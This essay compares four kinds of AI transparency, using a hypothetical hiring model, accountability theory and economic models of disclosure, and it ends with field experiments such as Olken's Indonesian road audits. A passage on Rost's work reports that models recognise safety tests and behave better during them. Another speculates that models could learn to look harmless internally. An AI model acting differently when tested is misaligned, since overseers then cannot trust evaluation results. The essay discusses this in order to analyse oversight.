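# Four kinds of AI transparency and what research on disclosure predicts for each

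## The four kinds of transparency and what accountability requires

In AI governance, transparency means arrangements that let outsiders find out how an AI system works, how its makers built it and what it has done. Lawmakers and campaigners usually ask for it in the hope of making the people who build and use AI answer for the results. The idea is older than AI. In *Understanding the Complex Dynamics of Transparency*, a study of Dutch schools and the Council of the European Union, Meijer (2013) defined it as the availability of information about an actor that lets others monitor its workings or performance.

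For AI, that definition covers four quite different things. Internal interpretability is a set of methods for finding out which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. Open weights let anyone download a model's trained parameters (the numbers set during training, often billions of them), with or without its data and code. Process disclosure means publishing statements about how an organisation builds, tests and governs a system. Outcome reporting means publishing records of what a system did in use, such as error rates, incidents and harms. A developer can supply any one of these and withhold the other three, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the others do.

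### One hiring model, seen four ways

Suppose a software company trains a language model to score job applications from 0 to 100. A hospital group buys it and sets it to reject everyone who scores below 60 before a recruiter sees their applications. A nurse in her fifties, with a long gap in her CV, is rejected twenty minutes after applying. She wants to know why, an employment regulator wants to know whether the hospital is breaking discrimination law, and a university researcher wants to know whether such models treat people fairly.

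Interpretability is most useful to researchers. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can search for directions that correspond to a concept such as race or expertise. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applied this method to CV screening. Given a bare test prompt, four models showed little bias between candidates who differed only in name or pronouns, but they showed more when the hiring prompts were more realistic. The researchers then found directions correlated with race and gender and deleted them while the models ran, which reduced the bias to typically under 1% and always below 2.4%.

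A regulator could learn from this that a remedy exists and that a vendor's clean score on a simple test proves little. The nurse would learn nothing about her own case. At most, she might read a general finding and wonder whether something similar had happened to her. For example, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Only people with access to a model's internals can check a study of its activations. For a closed model, that means the developer's staff and anyone they let in. Such a study also would not reveal the hospital's cut-off of 60.

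If the vendor built on a model with open weights, the researcher needs nobody's permission to test that model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers gave downloadable models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families 111 CVs for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. When they shifted the models' activations along a direction that represented expertise, hiring decisions changed noticeably in every model. Gemma models were sensitive to a candidate's expertise, while Llama models relied on other attributes. Anyone with the hardware and the skill can repeat such a test.

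The download omits everything the hospital and the vendor added, including the instructions around the model, the cut-off and any further training. The regulator would first have to confirm that the hospital runs the public model. The nurse could in principle run her CV through a copy at home, but her score would mean very little without the hospital's settings.

Process disclosure at least gives her something in plain words, perhaps a system card (a developer's document on a released model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) or a page about fair recruitment on the hospital's website. She might read that the vendor tests for bias every year and that a recruiter reviews every rejection. The second statement is false, but she cannot tell. Outsiders can rarely check such claims without access to the files, and there is reason to doubt them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in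 Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Raghavan and colleagues, who found that hiring-tool vendors' claims about reducing bias often lacked support.

The regulator gets more from the same page because it can hold a company to a published promise. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, rests on the same idea. The researcher gets an outline of who is responsible for what, but probably little engineering detail. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) found this pattern and concluded that organisational transparency cannot replace assurance about the system itself.

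Now suppose the hospital reports outcomes, and last year 41% of applicants under forty passed the screen, compared with 22% of those over fifty. The nurse has grounds for a complaint but still doesn't know why she was rejected. The regulator has a reason to investigate. The researcher can compare hospitals but cannot tell whether the gap comes from the model, the cut-off or differences among the applicants. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish the results of bias audits, which include roughly this kind of figure. The public sees only totals, and the hospital chose what to count. Checking the figures requires the applicants' records, which the hospital holds and a regulator may be able to demand.

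### What turns information into accountability

Even if the hospital published all four kinds, it would still not be accountable to the nurse as Bovens (2007) defines the term in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. For Bovens, an actor is accountable when it is obliged to explain and defend what it has done to some other party, which he calls a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences. The obligation matters because an actor free to give any account it pleases will give a flattering one. The forum matters because an explanation has to go to somebody in particular, such as a court, an audit office or a parliament. Information on a website may never reach anyone with both the wish and the standing to question it. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a synonym for it.

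Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think it is enough that the actor reports and the two sides debate. Bovens requires at least the possibility of sanctions, even if no one ever imposes them, because this separates being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. He counts fines, a lost career and humiliation in front of television cameras as consequences, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves the punishment to parliament. The stricter test seems better for AI companies, because a firm that takes questions at a press conference and then carries on as before would pass the looser one.

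If the nurse writes to the hospital and gets a form letter back, no one has held the hospital to account, however much it has published. If she goes to a tribunal that can demand the scoring records, question the head of recruitment and award damages, every element of accountability is present.

She may still have trouble finding the right defendant, because the vendor can blame the cut-off and the hospital can blame the model. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and notes that courts often get round it by treating an organisation as a single actor. That helps less when there are two organisations. The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider of a system and its deployer. Its obligations for high-risk uses, including recruitment, will take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary of the amended Act by the law firm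 Orrick.

An observation in Bovens's article suggests that publicity may have some effect even when the forum is mostly inactive. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports online. Few parents seem to have moved their children or complained as a result, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. How strong this effect is, and on whom, is an empirical question.

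### Telling the public and telling a regulator

A disclosure rule also has to specify who receives the information. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) cites a report for the European Parliament that distinguishes between transparency for everyone, for regulatory staff, for third-party forensic analysts and for researchers.

A regulator can inspect material that nobody should publish, such as individual CVs, or that no company will publish, such as its source code. It can also ask follow-up questions. If it has the power to punish as well, it comes close to Bovens's forum by design. But everyone else has to trust the regulator, since outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is doing its job.

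Publication reaches many more readers, including intermediaries such as journalists, researchers, auditors, investors and campaign groups, who read disclosures and act on them for others. But published disclosures contain less, because the company has removed whatever is private or commercially valuable. The public can't always ask for the rest, since freedom of information laws do not cover private businesses, as Heald (2022) points out in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*. A citizen might obtain recruitment records from a public hospital but nothing from its software supplier. The two routes can still support each other, as when a newspaper notices the 22% and the regulator then opens the logs.

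### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

Heald's central distinction is between event and process transparency. Event transparency means reporting inputs, outputs or outcomes. Process transparency covers what happens inside the organisation, which Heald divides into procedures (the rules) and operations (how staff apply them in actual cases). British universities, for example, publish their rules for marking examinations but not individual markers' scores. Outcome reporting is event transparency, while process disclosure by AI companies mostly concerns procedures. The nurse wants operational information about what happened to a particular applicant on a particular day, which a general document about the system will not contain. Interpretability and open weights have no obvious place in the scheme, which Heald devised for organisations run by people.

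The machine-learning paper *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behaviour-based transparency, which is insight into how a model reaches its decisions, from process-based transparency, which covers the surrounding pipeline, including the model's intended use, the origin of its data, its evaluation and the team responsible. The paper suggests that an executive deciding whether to adopt a model may get more from a short document about process than from seeing how much each input counted in five sample predictions. Behaviour-based transparency is broader than internal interpretability because it includes methods that only vary a model's inputs and observe its outputs. Neither category separates out the record of what happened to people once the system was in use, which is a serious gap if the aim is accountability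 for harm.

Heald's other pair, nominal and effective transparency, applies to all four kinds. Transparency is nominal when an organisation appears to comply with the rules but the information never reaches its audience. It is effective when an audience can find, understand and use what the organisation has published. Both can rise together for a while, but nominal transparency can then keep rising while effective transparency falls. Heald calls the gap between them the transparency illusion. His example is the British Treasury. Britain scores highly on international indices of fiscal openness, yet for more than 25 years the Treasury denied that keeping liabilities off the government's balance sheet was its reason for favouring public-private partnerships. In 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this was the key motivation.

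A similar gap appears in how people rate AI transparency today. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. The groups broadly agreed on what transparency is for, mainly accuracy and privacy. But 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers said current practice reflected their needs very well, against 28% of users. The researchers recruited through an online panel and their own contacts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Users' lower rating is what one would expect if builders write mostly for other builders.

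### Transparency as an answer to somebody's question

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang argue in *Transparency as Answerability* (October 2026) that a system is transparent only to a particular role, such as candidate or appeals assessor, and only to the degree that people in that role can get answers to their legitimate questions.

They make this formal. Someone in a given role has a set of questions, some knowledge of the system's layout, and some access to records of actual runs. A question is a set of rival possibilities, and the person can answer it when everything compatible with what they know falls within exactly one of them. "Does the scoring use the CV?" is a question about layout, and a good description of the system settles it. That description may not settle "Did a machine or a person score me?", because the layout can permit both. In that case, only a record of that candidate's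 run can answer the question.

Brännström and colleagues tried this on a real case, a municipality that was considering a commercial recruitment tool. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Most candidates get automated scores, but a minority are scored by outsourced human evaluators, and the recruiter couldn't tell from the results which candidates these were. The researchers compared the existing process with three ways of fitting the same software into it. In the lightest use, the tool only took in applications and filtered them on hard requirements, and people could answer the same questions as before. In the heaviest use, nobody on the municipality's side looked at candidates below a ranking threshold, and the recruiter could no longer answer whether such a candidate met the criteria.

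In some ways, the tool made the selection process easier to check. The old selection meetings had left hardly any notes, so an appeals assessor could not tell from the records whether staff had followed the procedure. Once the tool did the scoring, an assessor could partly answer that question. After the assessment, the municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

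This is one case, the verdicts are the researchers' own, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to carry out the assessment. The method takes the list of legitimate questions as given and does not consider whether anyone would understand the answers, which was Heald's worry. Bovens's condition also still applies, since the paper observes that people who have the right information but no mandate to act on it cannot exercise real oversight.

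### Two ways to comply without improving

Gaming means improving the published figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Suppose the hospital must report how many qualified applicants its screen wrongly rejects. The hospital could halve its reported error rate by marking borderline rejections as "application on hold", but the same people would still not get interviews.

Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and offices a rule requires without changing practice. For example, suppose a rule requires human review of rejections, and a hospital appoints a fairness reviewer who approves the week's 900 rejections on Friday afternoon without opening a file. The hospital can then truthfully state on its website that it has a reviewer.

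Publishing numbers tends to lead to the first problem, and describing procedures to the second. Heald advises similar caution about scores on transparency indices, because organisations learn what assessors look for and get better at reporting in approved ways. The economist Andrea Prat's model of when an employer gains from seeing an employee's actions shows that watching people more closely may not solve the problem.

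### Borrowing evidence from other industries

Most AI disclosure rules are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects. But hospitals, factories, food companies and governments have published figures about themselves for decades. Some did so under laws that covered certain organisations and missed similar ones, and researchers have used the difference to estimate the effects of disclosure. A comparison with AI is fair when the kind of disclosure is the same and three conditions are similar: how easily the discloser can distort the figure, whether anyone can measure the same thing independently, and what the reader can do about bad news. A diner who sees a poor hygiene grade can eat next door, but the nurse cannot choose the software that reads her application. We can therefore learn little about her situation from restaurants, though we may learn something about the hospital's,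 since it can change supplier. Software also changes faster than a kitchen does, so last year's pass rates are for an older version if the vendor has since updated the model.

| Kind | What it reveals | Who can check it | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal interpretability | Computations behind a model's behaviour | People with access to the model's internals | How the deployer uses the model; what happened to individuals |
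| Open weights | The trained parameters themselves | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Often the training data; the deployer's settings and records |
| Process disclosure | How an organisation says it builds, tests and governs a system | Insiders, auditors, regulators with powers to inspect | Whether practice matches the description |
| Outcome reporting | What the system did in use, usually as totals | Whoever holds or can demand the underlying records | Causes; the reasons for any single decision |

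## What economic models predict about disclosure

A company that knows more than its customers can choose how much to tell them. Economists have modelled that choice since around 1980, and their best-known result is that sellers may reveal nearly everything even when no law requires it. Other models show how people can behave worse when outsiders know more about them. Most of this work describes simple markets and workplaces, so it needs some adapting to apply to AI developers.

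### Why silence can be bad news

Suppose four developers sell hiring models whose quality scores, out of 100, are 90, 70, 50 and 10. Each developer knows its own score. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and they pay in proportion to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes a score, customers expect the average, 55, from every developer.

The developer with 90 then gains 35 points by publishing, and the one with 70 gains 15. The developer with 50 would rather stay silent and have customers assume it scored 55. But once the top two have published, customers know that the silent developers scored 50 and 10, so they expect an average of 30 from each. The developer with 50 therefore publishes too. Customers can now work out that the last developer scored 10, so it gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

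Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the pressure to disclose applies even to a monopolist whom customers will never meet again. His example is a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the customer assumes that an unlabeled box is empty.

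Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The customer responds to any omission with "extreme skepticism", assuming the omitted facts are as bad as they could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Where this holds, a law against lying is enough, and also requiring sellers to disclose would add paperwork but little information.

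### Where unravelling breaks down for AI

The result holds only when information is cheap to publish and easy to check, and when the audience understands it and distrusts those who withhold it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists eight assumptions in all and notes that many are strong. Some of them hold for AI developers some of the time.

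If publishing costs each of the four developers the equivalent of 25 points, the developers at 90 and 70 still publish, but the one at 50 does not. It would be left with 25, which is less than the 30 it gets if it and the developer at 10 both stay silent. Customers can then infer from silence only that a developer is in the bottom half. Publishing a test score costs an AI company very little, but releasing a model's weights can give competitors years of work. A developer that keeps its weights closed may therefore have an excellent model, so customers would be wrong to assume the worst. Dranove and Jin also report that when cost is the only reason for silence, a law that makes everyone disclose does more harm than good.

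Grossman limits his argument to statements that a third party can check cheaply after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "Our model is safe" is too vague for the same reason. "Our screen passed 22% of applicants over fifty" can be checked, like the diamond's weight, if somebody can get the records. A hospital's claim that a recruiter reviews every rejection is precise enough, but an applicant has no way to check it.

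Grossman suggests guarantees as a way around this problem. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. The maker of a sound car can afford to guarantee it, so buyers can treat a missing guarantee as a sign of a worse car. An AI vendor could similarly promise to pay for certain failures, and a hospital might learn more from that promise than from forty pages about testing. The vendor and buyer would have to agree on what counts as a failure, though, and a wrongly rejected applicant is much harder to identify than a broken-down car.

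Customers often rely on someone else to check quality, and Dranove and Jin use bond ratings to explain the problems this creates. The company that issues a bond chooses the rating agency and pays it, so the agency has a reason to be generous. Even honest ratings can mislead if the seller chooses which ones to publish. An AI developer that hires its own auditors can do the same. If three unbiased auditors give its model scores of 40, 50 and 60 and the developer publishes only the 60, the public figure is too high.

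Unravelling also assumes that sellers know their own quality and that customers know they do. Suppose there are eight developers instead of four, two at each level of quality, and only one in each pair has tested its model. The tested developers at 90, 70 and 50 publish their results. The silent group consists of the four untested developers and the tested one at 10, and its average is 46. The tested developer at 10 can hide among companies that have nothing to report. This problem seems serious for AI, because nobody knows how a model treats older nurses with gaps in their CVs until somebody tests it. A disclosure law can make things worse. Dranove and Jin cite models in which sellers who must publish all their findings look for fewer of them, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects.

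In a variant of Milgrom's model, the customer has time to take in only some of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs forty tests and its customers will read about only five, the developer will report the best five. A rational customer will assume that the other 35 results are no better than the worst of those five, but she won't learn which of them were very bad.

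Many readers are also less suspicious than Milgrom's customer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders withheld unfavourable information and many receivers were not sceptical enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. If half the customers of the original four developers take silence to mean average quality, customers will on average rate the developer with 10 at 32.5.

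Finally, the reader has to be able to reward good news. The hospital in the hiring example might pay more for a fairer model, but the rejected nurse, whom an unfair model harms, isn't a customer. Sellers may also share an interest in withholding bad news about their whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful, because the news would have reduced demand for every brand. AI developers could have the same reason to avoid publishing research on harms common to all large models.

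Voluntary disclosure is therefore most likely for test scores that expert corporate buyers care about and can reproduce, and least likely for harms to people who never chose the product.

### The expert who wants to look able

Making information public can also change the behaviour it describes. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked when an employer is better off not seeing what an expert does. His answer distinguishes seeing the expert's action from seeing its consequence.

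Fund management is one of the settings Prat has in mind, so this illustration uses a manager who bets on whether a share will rise or fall. The numbers below come from Prat's example.

1. The manager is good or bad, with equal odds. Neither she nor her investor knows which.
2. The share will rise or fall, also with equal odds.
3. She receives a private signal about the share. For a bad manager, the signal is a coin toss. A good manager always gets the signal "rise" before a rise, but before a fall her signal is a coin toss too.
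4. She bets. The investor gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.
5. The investor revises his belief that she is good. She cares only about this belief, because her career depends on it.

These odds produce eight equally likely cases.

| | Signal "rise" | Signal "fall" |
|---|---|---|
| Good manager, share rises | 2 cases | 0 cases |
| Good manager, share falls | 1 case | 1 case |
| Bad manager, share rises | 1 case | 1 case |
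| Bad manager, share falls | 1 case | 1 case |

Suppose first that the investor sees only the profit or loss. If the manager follows her signal, she is right in five of the eight cases. Three of those five involve a good manager, so a profit raises the investor's belief that she is good from 1/2 to 3/5. Only one of the three losing cases involves a good manager, so a loss lowers that belief to 1/3. (The 2005 manuscript gives this figure as 2/5, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect the argument.) The manager therefore wants to be right as often as possible. When her signal is "fall", the share falls in two cases out of three, so she bets on a fall. The investor's expected payoff is 5/8.

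Now suppose he can also see her trades and still expects her to follow her signal. A correct bet on a rise raises his belief that she is a good manager to 2/3, and a wrong one leaves it at 1/2. A correct bet on a fall also leaves it at 1/2, but a wrong one lowers it to zero, because a good manager never gets a "fall" signal before a rise. Whatever the share does, she looks at least as good if she bet on a rise. She therefore ignores a "fall" signal, since she can expect a reputation of 5/9 by ignoring it and only 1/3 by following it.

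The investor can work this out too, so he expects every manager to bet on a rise. He therefore learns nothing from the trades, and his belief stays at 1/2. The manager is right only when the share happens to rise, so the investor's expected payoff drops from 5/8 to 1/2. He loses both useful decisions and the chance to find out whether she is any good. Prat proves that in this example no equilibrium with visible trades conveys any information, even if the manager can randomise.

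The result depends on uneven ability. In this example, a manager's skill shows only before a rise, so a "rise" signal is much better news about her than a "fall" signal. If a good manager could also recognise at least 75% of falls, she would follow her signal even with the investor watching. He would then lose nothing by seeing the trades and would learn more about her. Prat's model therefore doesn't support secrecy in general. But in the model, the investor gains most from looking at a trade afterwards in exactly those cases where he should have promised not to look.

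Process disclosure is the closest AI equivalent of visible trades. If outsiders judge a developer by whether it does what they expect a careful developer to do, it will run the usual tests and adopt the usual thresholds, even if its own staff have found signs that some other test matters more. Its published safety framework would look responsible, but outsiders would learn little from it about whether the company has any special competence. Prat's model shows only that developers could have a reason to behave this way, not that they do. Studies of central bank transcripts and an experiment in Vietnam's legislature provide evidence on whether people respond like this.

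### Why actions and consequences go together

Fear of being wrong might stop a manager from conforming. Prat therefore also varied how likely the investor is to learn the consequences of the manager's actions. He found that the more often consequences become known, the more of the manager's actions the investor can safely observe. Prat calls information about actions and information about consequences complements.

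Suppose instead that a good manager recognises 80% of falls, which is above the 75% threshold. If the investor sees both the trade and its result, the manager follows her signal. If he sees the trade but never learns the result, a bet on a rise gives her a reputation of 6/11 (about 55%) and a bet on a fall gives her 4/9 (about 44%), so she bets on a rise every time. The investor sees her trades in both cases, and she conforms only because he doesn't see the results.

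The results of political decisions often take years to appear. Prat gives the example of a health system reform, whose provisions the public can read immediately but whose effects emerge slowly. He infers that governments should keep decisions confidential until people can see their consequences, and notes that more than thirty countries with open government codes allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a decision until the government has carried it out.

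The public can read an AI developer's safety framework on the day it appears, but may not hear about failures for months, if ever. Prat's model suggests that process disclosure will encourage more conformity when outcome reporting is weak, so a thorough description of procedures is not a substitute for a record of results.

### When mistakes have unequal costs

Prat treats information about consequences as beneficial. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that this conclusion changes when some mistakes do much more harm than others. An expert whose results are visible may choose the option most likely to prove right, even when another option would do less expected harm.

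A reviewer might believe that a new model has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Launching a flawed model would do 100 units of harm, and delaying a sound one would do 5. The expected harm is 10 from launching and 4.5 from delaying, so she should delay. But if she recommends a launch, she will be right nine times out of ten. If her reputation depends on how often she turns out to be right, she has a reason to recommend launching.

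The obvious remedy is to judge performance by the size of mistakes as well as their number. An incident report that counts a misspelt name and a wrongly denied cancer scan as one error each would encourage the wrong behaviour, even if every entry were accurate.

Fox and Van Weelden also consider an audience that starts out nearly sure of the right answer. They find that it is never best for this audience to observe both the action and its consequence. If seeing consequences helps, the audience does better to see only those. This is a reason not to read Prat simply as advice to publish everything. The finding may well matter for AI, because most releases don't cause a disaster and most people expect the next one not to. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain its conduct, which is difficult if nobody may see the conduct. A regulator could examine it privately, but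 the developer would still feel pressure to conform if it cares about the regulator's opinion.

### What happens to the work nobody measures

Many employers pay a fixed salary even when they could measure output and their staff would work harder for a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that they do so because most jobs involve several tasks, and a strong reward for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others. The same reasoning applies well beyond wages.

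A hypothetical vendor has ten engineers who can work on reducing gender bias, which the vendor must report by law, or on improving security, which it doesn't have to report. Five engineers on either problem produce 80 units of benefit. Ten produce only 100, because the first five have already made the easy improvements. An even split yields a total of 160. If customers choose vendors by the bias figure alone, the vendor assigns all ten engineers to reducing bias. This raises the benefit from work on bias from 80 to 100 but lowers the total from 160 to 100.

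The reported figure is accurate and bias really has fallen, so this isn't gaming, and an auditor who checked the figure would find nothing wrong. The damage is to security, which the report doesn't cover.

The example assumes that the tasks compete for the same engineers. But work on one task can also help with the other. For example, if a vendor replaces badly documented training data, both problems become easier to find. Rewarding the reported figure would then improve both. So the model's prediction for a disclosure rule depends on what else the company's engineers could be doing.

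Dranove and Jin describe similar results for disclosure itself, where the reward comes from customers. A company that must reveal one dimension of quality may invest in it and cut back on the rest. They also note that a health insurer that publishes its members' average satisfaction has a reason to improve preventive care, which most members use, and to neglect cancer care, which few need. A company that publishes its hiring model's overall error rate would have the same reason to neglect small groups of applicants. Disclosure can also lead to gaming, as when hospital report cards encourage doctors to avoid the sickest patients.

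Regulators can respond by measuring more things or by attaching weaker rewards to what they measure. The fixed salary is an example of the second approach. A regulator that can measure only a small part of what it cares about might do better to respond to a bad figure with an inspection than with an automatic fine.

### Does disclosure stop working once its subject adapts?

More recently, Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure has a limit that better rules can't remove. The paper compares six governance arrangements, from software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending to the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers. It identifies six reasons why overseers may fail to see what they need to see: commercial secrecy, the volume of information, the translation of law into technical standards, a lack of suitable ways to verify capabilities,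 systems that respond to being tested, and companies that design and grade their own tests.

Rost separates the last two from the rest because disclosure can restore the overseer's view only while the subject of oversight is passive. For example, the sentencing software is a simple statistical tool whose maker keeps its workings secret, so a court could order the maker to reveal them. Publishing more no longer solves the problem once the subject adapts to disclosure, or controls both the disclosure and its interpretation.

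This is too broad as a claim about companies. Adaptation defeats disclosure only when the subject can change the published information without changing what the audience cares about. Every seller in the unravelling model adapts to its audience, and that is why the information comes out. The developer with 50 publishes because it knows what customers will infer if it doesn't. Prat's manager adapts too, and whether that does harm depends on what the investor can see and how the manager's skill is distributed.

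The argument is stronger for AI systems themselves. Rost cites research in which leading models detected safety evaluations with an accuracy approaching 80%, and argues that they adjust their behaviour accordingly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of their tests, so a developer that publishes every result will still give the public a figure five times too low. None of the older economic models covers this case, because in them the sellers know what they are selling.

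Some kinds of disclosure may still work. Records from actual use would still include the 10%, if users notice the misbehaviour and someone counts it. Looking inside the model might reveal that it has detected a test. Rost doubts that even full access to the weights and training logs would establish how a model will behave after release, but that doubt concerns current methods, and researchers can test it. Leading developers also withhold a lot of ordinary information for commercial reasons, and a law could make them publish it however capable their models are.

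Companies that assess themselves lack an outside body with the power to question them, but a legislature can create one. Rost's comparison includes an example. Makers of AI medical devices largely report problems themselves once a device is on the market, yet Rost rates accountability as strong under the US Food and Drug Administration's regime, in which the agency can order recalls.

The evidence behind the general pattern is thin, as Rost acknowledges. One person devised the six criteria and applied them to every case. In five of the cases, ordered from least to most capable AI, Rost finds weaknesses on 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 criteria. Without the voluntary commitments, which have no legal force, little of the trend remains. The most capable systems also have the weakest institutions around them, and six cases are too few to tell whether capability or weak institutions explain the pattern.

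### What the models predict for each kind of transparency

The table applies each model to the four kinds of AI transparency. Most entries are extrapolations, since only Rost wrote about AI.

| Model | Internal interpretability | Open weights | Process disclosure | Outcome reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unravelling: Grossman and Milgrom | Little pressure to publish, because few readers can check or understand the findings | Easy to check but costly to release, so a closed model is not necessarily a bad one | Good and bad developers can make the same claims where nobody can check them | Good performers publish if others can check the records and readers distrust silence |
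| Career concerns: Prat | Harmful only if developers or models face pressure to look right inside | Helps outsiders test for consequences themselves | Encourages conventional choices, especially where results stay hidden | Improves decisions and makes process disclosure safer |
| Unequal errors: Fox and Van Weelden | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Can do harm when added to outcome reports, if the audience is already nearly sure of the answer | Can favour the choice most likely to prove right over the safest one |
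| Several tasks: Holmstrom and Milgrom | Effort goes to whatever the tools can detect | Less distortion, because outsiders choose what to measure | Effort goes to documents | Effort goes to the harms that count and away from the rest |
| Adaptation: Rost | Access to internals may not be enough | Access to weights may not be enough | Published test results mislead if models recognise tests | Records of real use avoid the test problem, but the company may control the report |

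Prat's model fits interpretability least well. It assumes an expert who has a career and wants a good reputation, whereas a trained AI model has no career and wants no reputation in any ordinary sense. Training could have a similar effect if developers rewarded an AI model for internal activity that looks harmless, since it might then learn to look harmless without being so. This is only an analogy, and the mathematical result for the fund manager doesn't prove that it holds.

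Companies fit the model better, though not perfectly. Prat assumes that the employer can't write a contract that pays according to results, so only reputation motivates the expert. AI developers also care about revenue, and customers can negotiate penalties with them and regulators can fine them. A large developer also has many employees with different aims, and the person who writes the system card may have no say over the launch date.

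In Prat's model, the investor also learns whether the manager was right, whichever investment she chose. With AI, the evidence often comes only if the developer launches. If a developer holds back a model that would have caused serious harm, the public may never find out that the decision was right, so people who rely on outcome reports will tend to give the developer too little credit for its caution.

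The models also predict the direction of an effect much better than its size. Among the four developers at the start, the one with a quality of 10 gains 4.5 points from silence if a tenth of customers assume that a silent developer is average. If nine-tenths do, it gains 42.5 points, and the developer with a quality of 50 stays silent too. We can't determine from theory alone which case is closer to the truth.

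## Randomised experiments with disclosure

Most measurements of the effects of disclosure come from research on governments. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and Cucciniello, 2017) reviewed 187 studies of government transparency published between 1990 and 2015. The table counts the empirical findings on each aim that researchers hoped transparency would serve.

| Aim | Helped | Mixed results | No effect | Harmed |
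|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less corruption | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better financial management | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Citizens' satisfaction | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citizens' participation | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Government performance | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimacy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust in government | 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Accountability | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Decision-making | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Transparency was most effective at preventing the misuse of public money. Only six of the sixteen findings on accountability, the goal of most people who call for AI transparency, were clearly positive. The reviewers attributed this to a lack of forums in which citizens could act on what they learned, much as one would expect from Bovens's definition of accountability.

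A count like this gives a small survey the same weight as a large trial, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so seven out of seven on corruption is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the studies did not distinguish the effects of different kinds of transparency. Surveys tended to find that transparency and trust were positively associated, while experiments and case studies gave more negative or mixed results.

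That discrepancy is a good reason to prefer experiments. A well-run council may be more willing than a badly run one to publish its accounts, and its residents may trust it more because it is well run. A survey would then find openness and trust in the same places even if neither caused the other. If researchers choose at random which councils publish their accounts, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

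### Auditors and villagers in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its ordinary budget for a year. After the villages won the money but before work began, officials in a randomly chosen group learned that the central government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project, compared with a chance of about 4% in the other villages. The auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, so officials who stole risked disgrace even though prosecutions were rare.

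People don't report their own theft, so Olken needed an independent estimate. His engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used these data to estimate what each road should have cost, then subtracted that from what the village said it had spent to calculate the missing money. He also had test roads built to measure how much gravel is lost without any theft.

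About 28% of spending was missing in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19% in villages with it. Olken estimates that the guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by roughly eight percentage points. The estimate varies somewhat with the method. One version, which effectively drops part of the sample, gives 4.8 points for the roads alone and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Villages that the auditors visited only after construction improved about as much as those they also visited during it, which suggests that the threat of an audit caused the improvement.

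Still, nearly a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural. For instance, officials in 38% of villages had not followed the rules for buying materials, and 17% of villages had too few receipts. Missing receipts are suspicious but not enough to convict anyone. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimated loss under audit was only about 6%. Olken takes this to mean that audits and punishment reinforce each other. He did not assign the election dates, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

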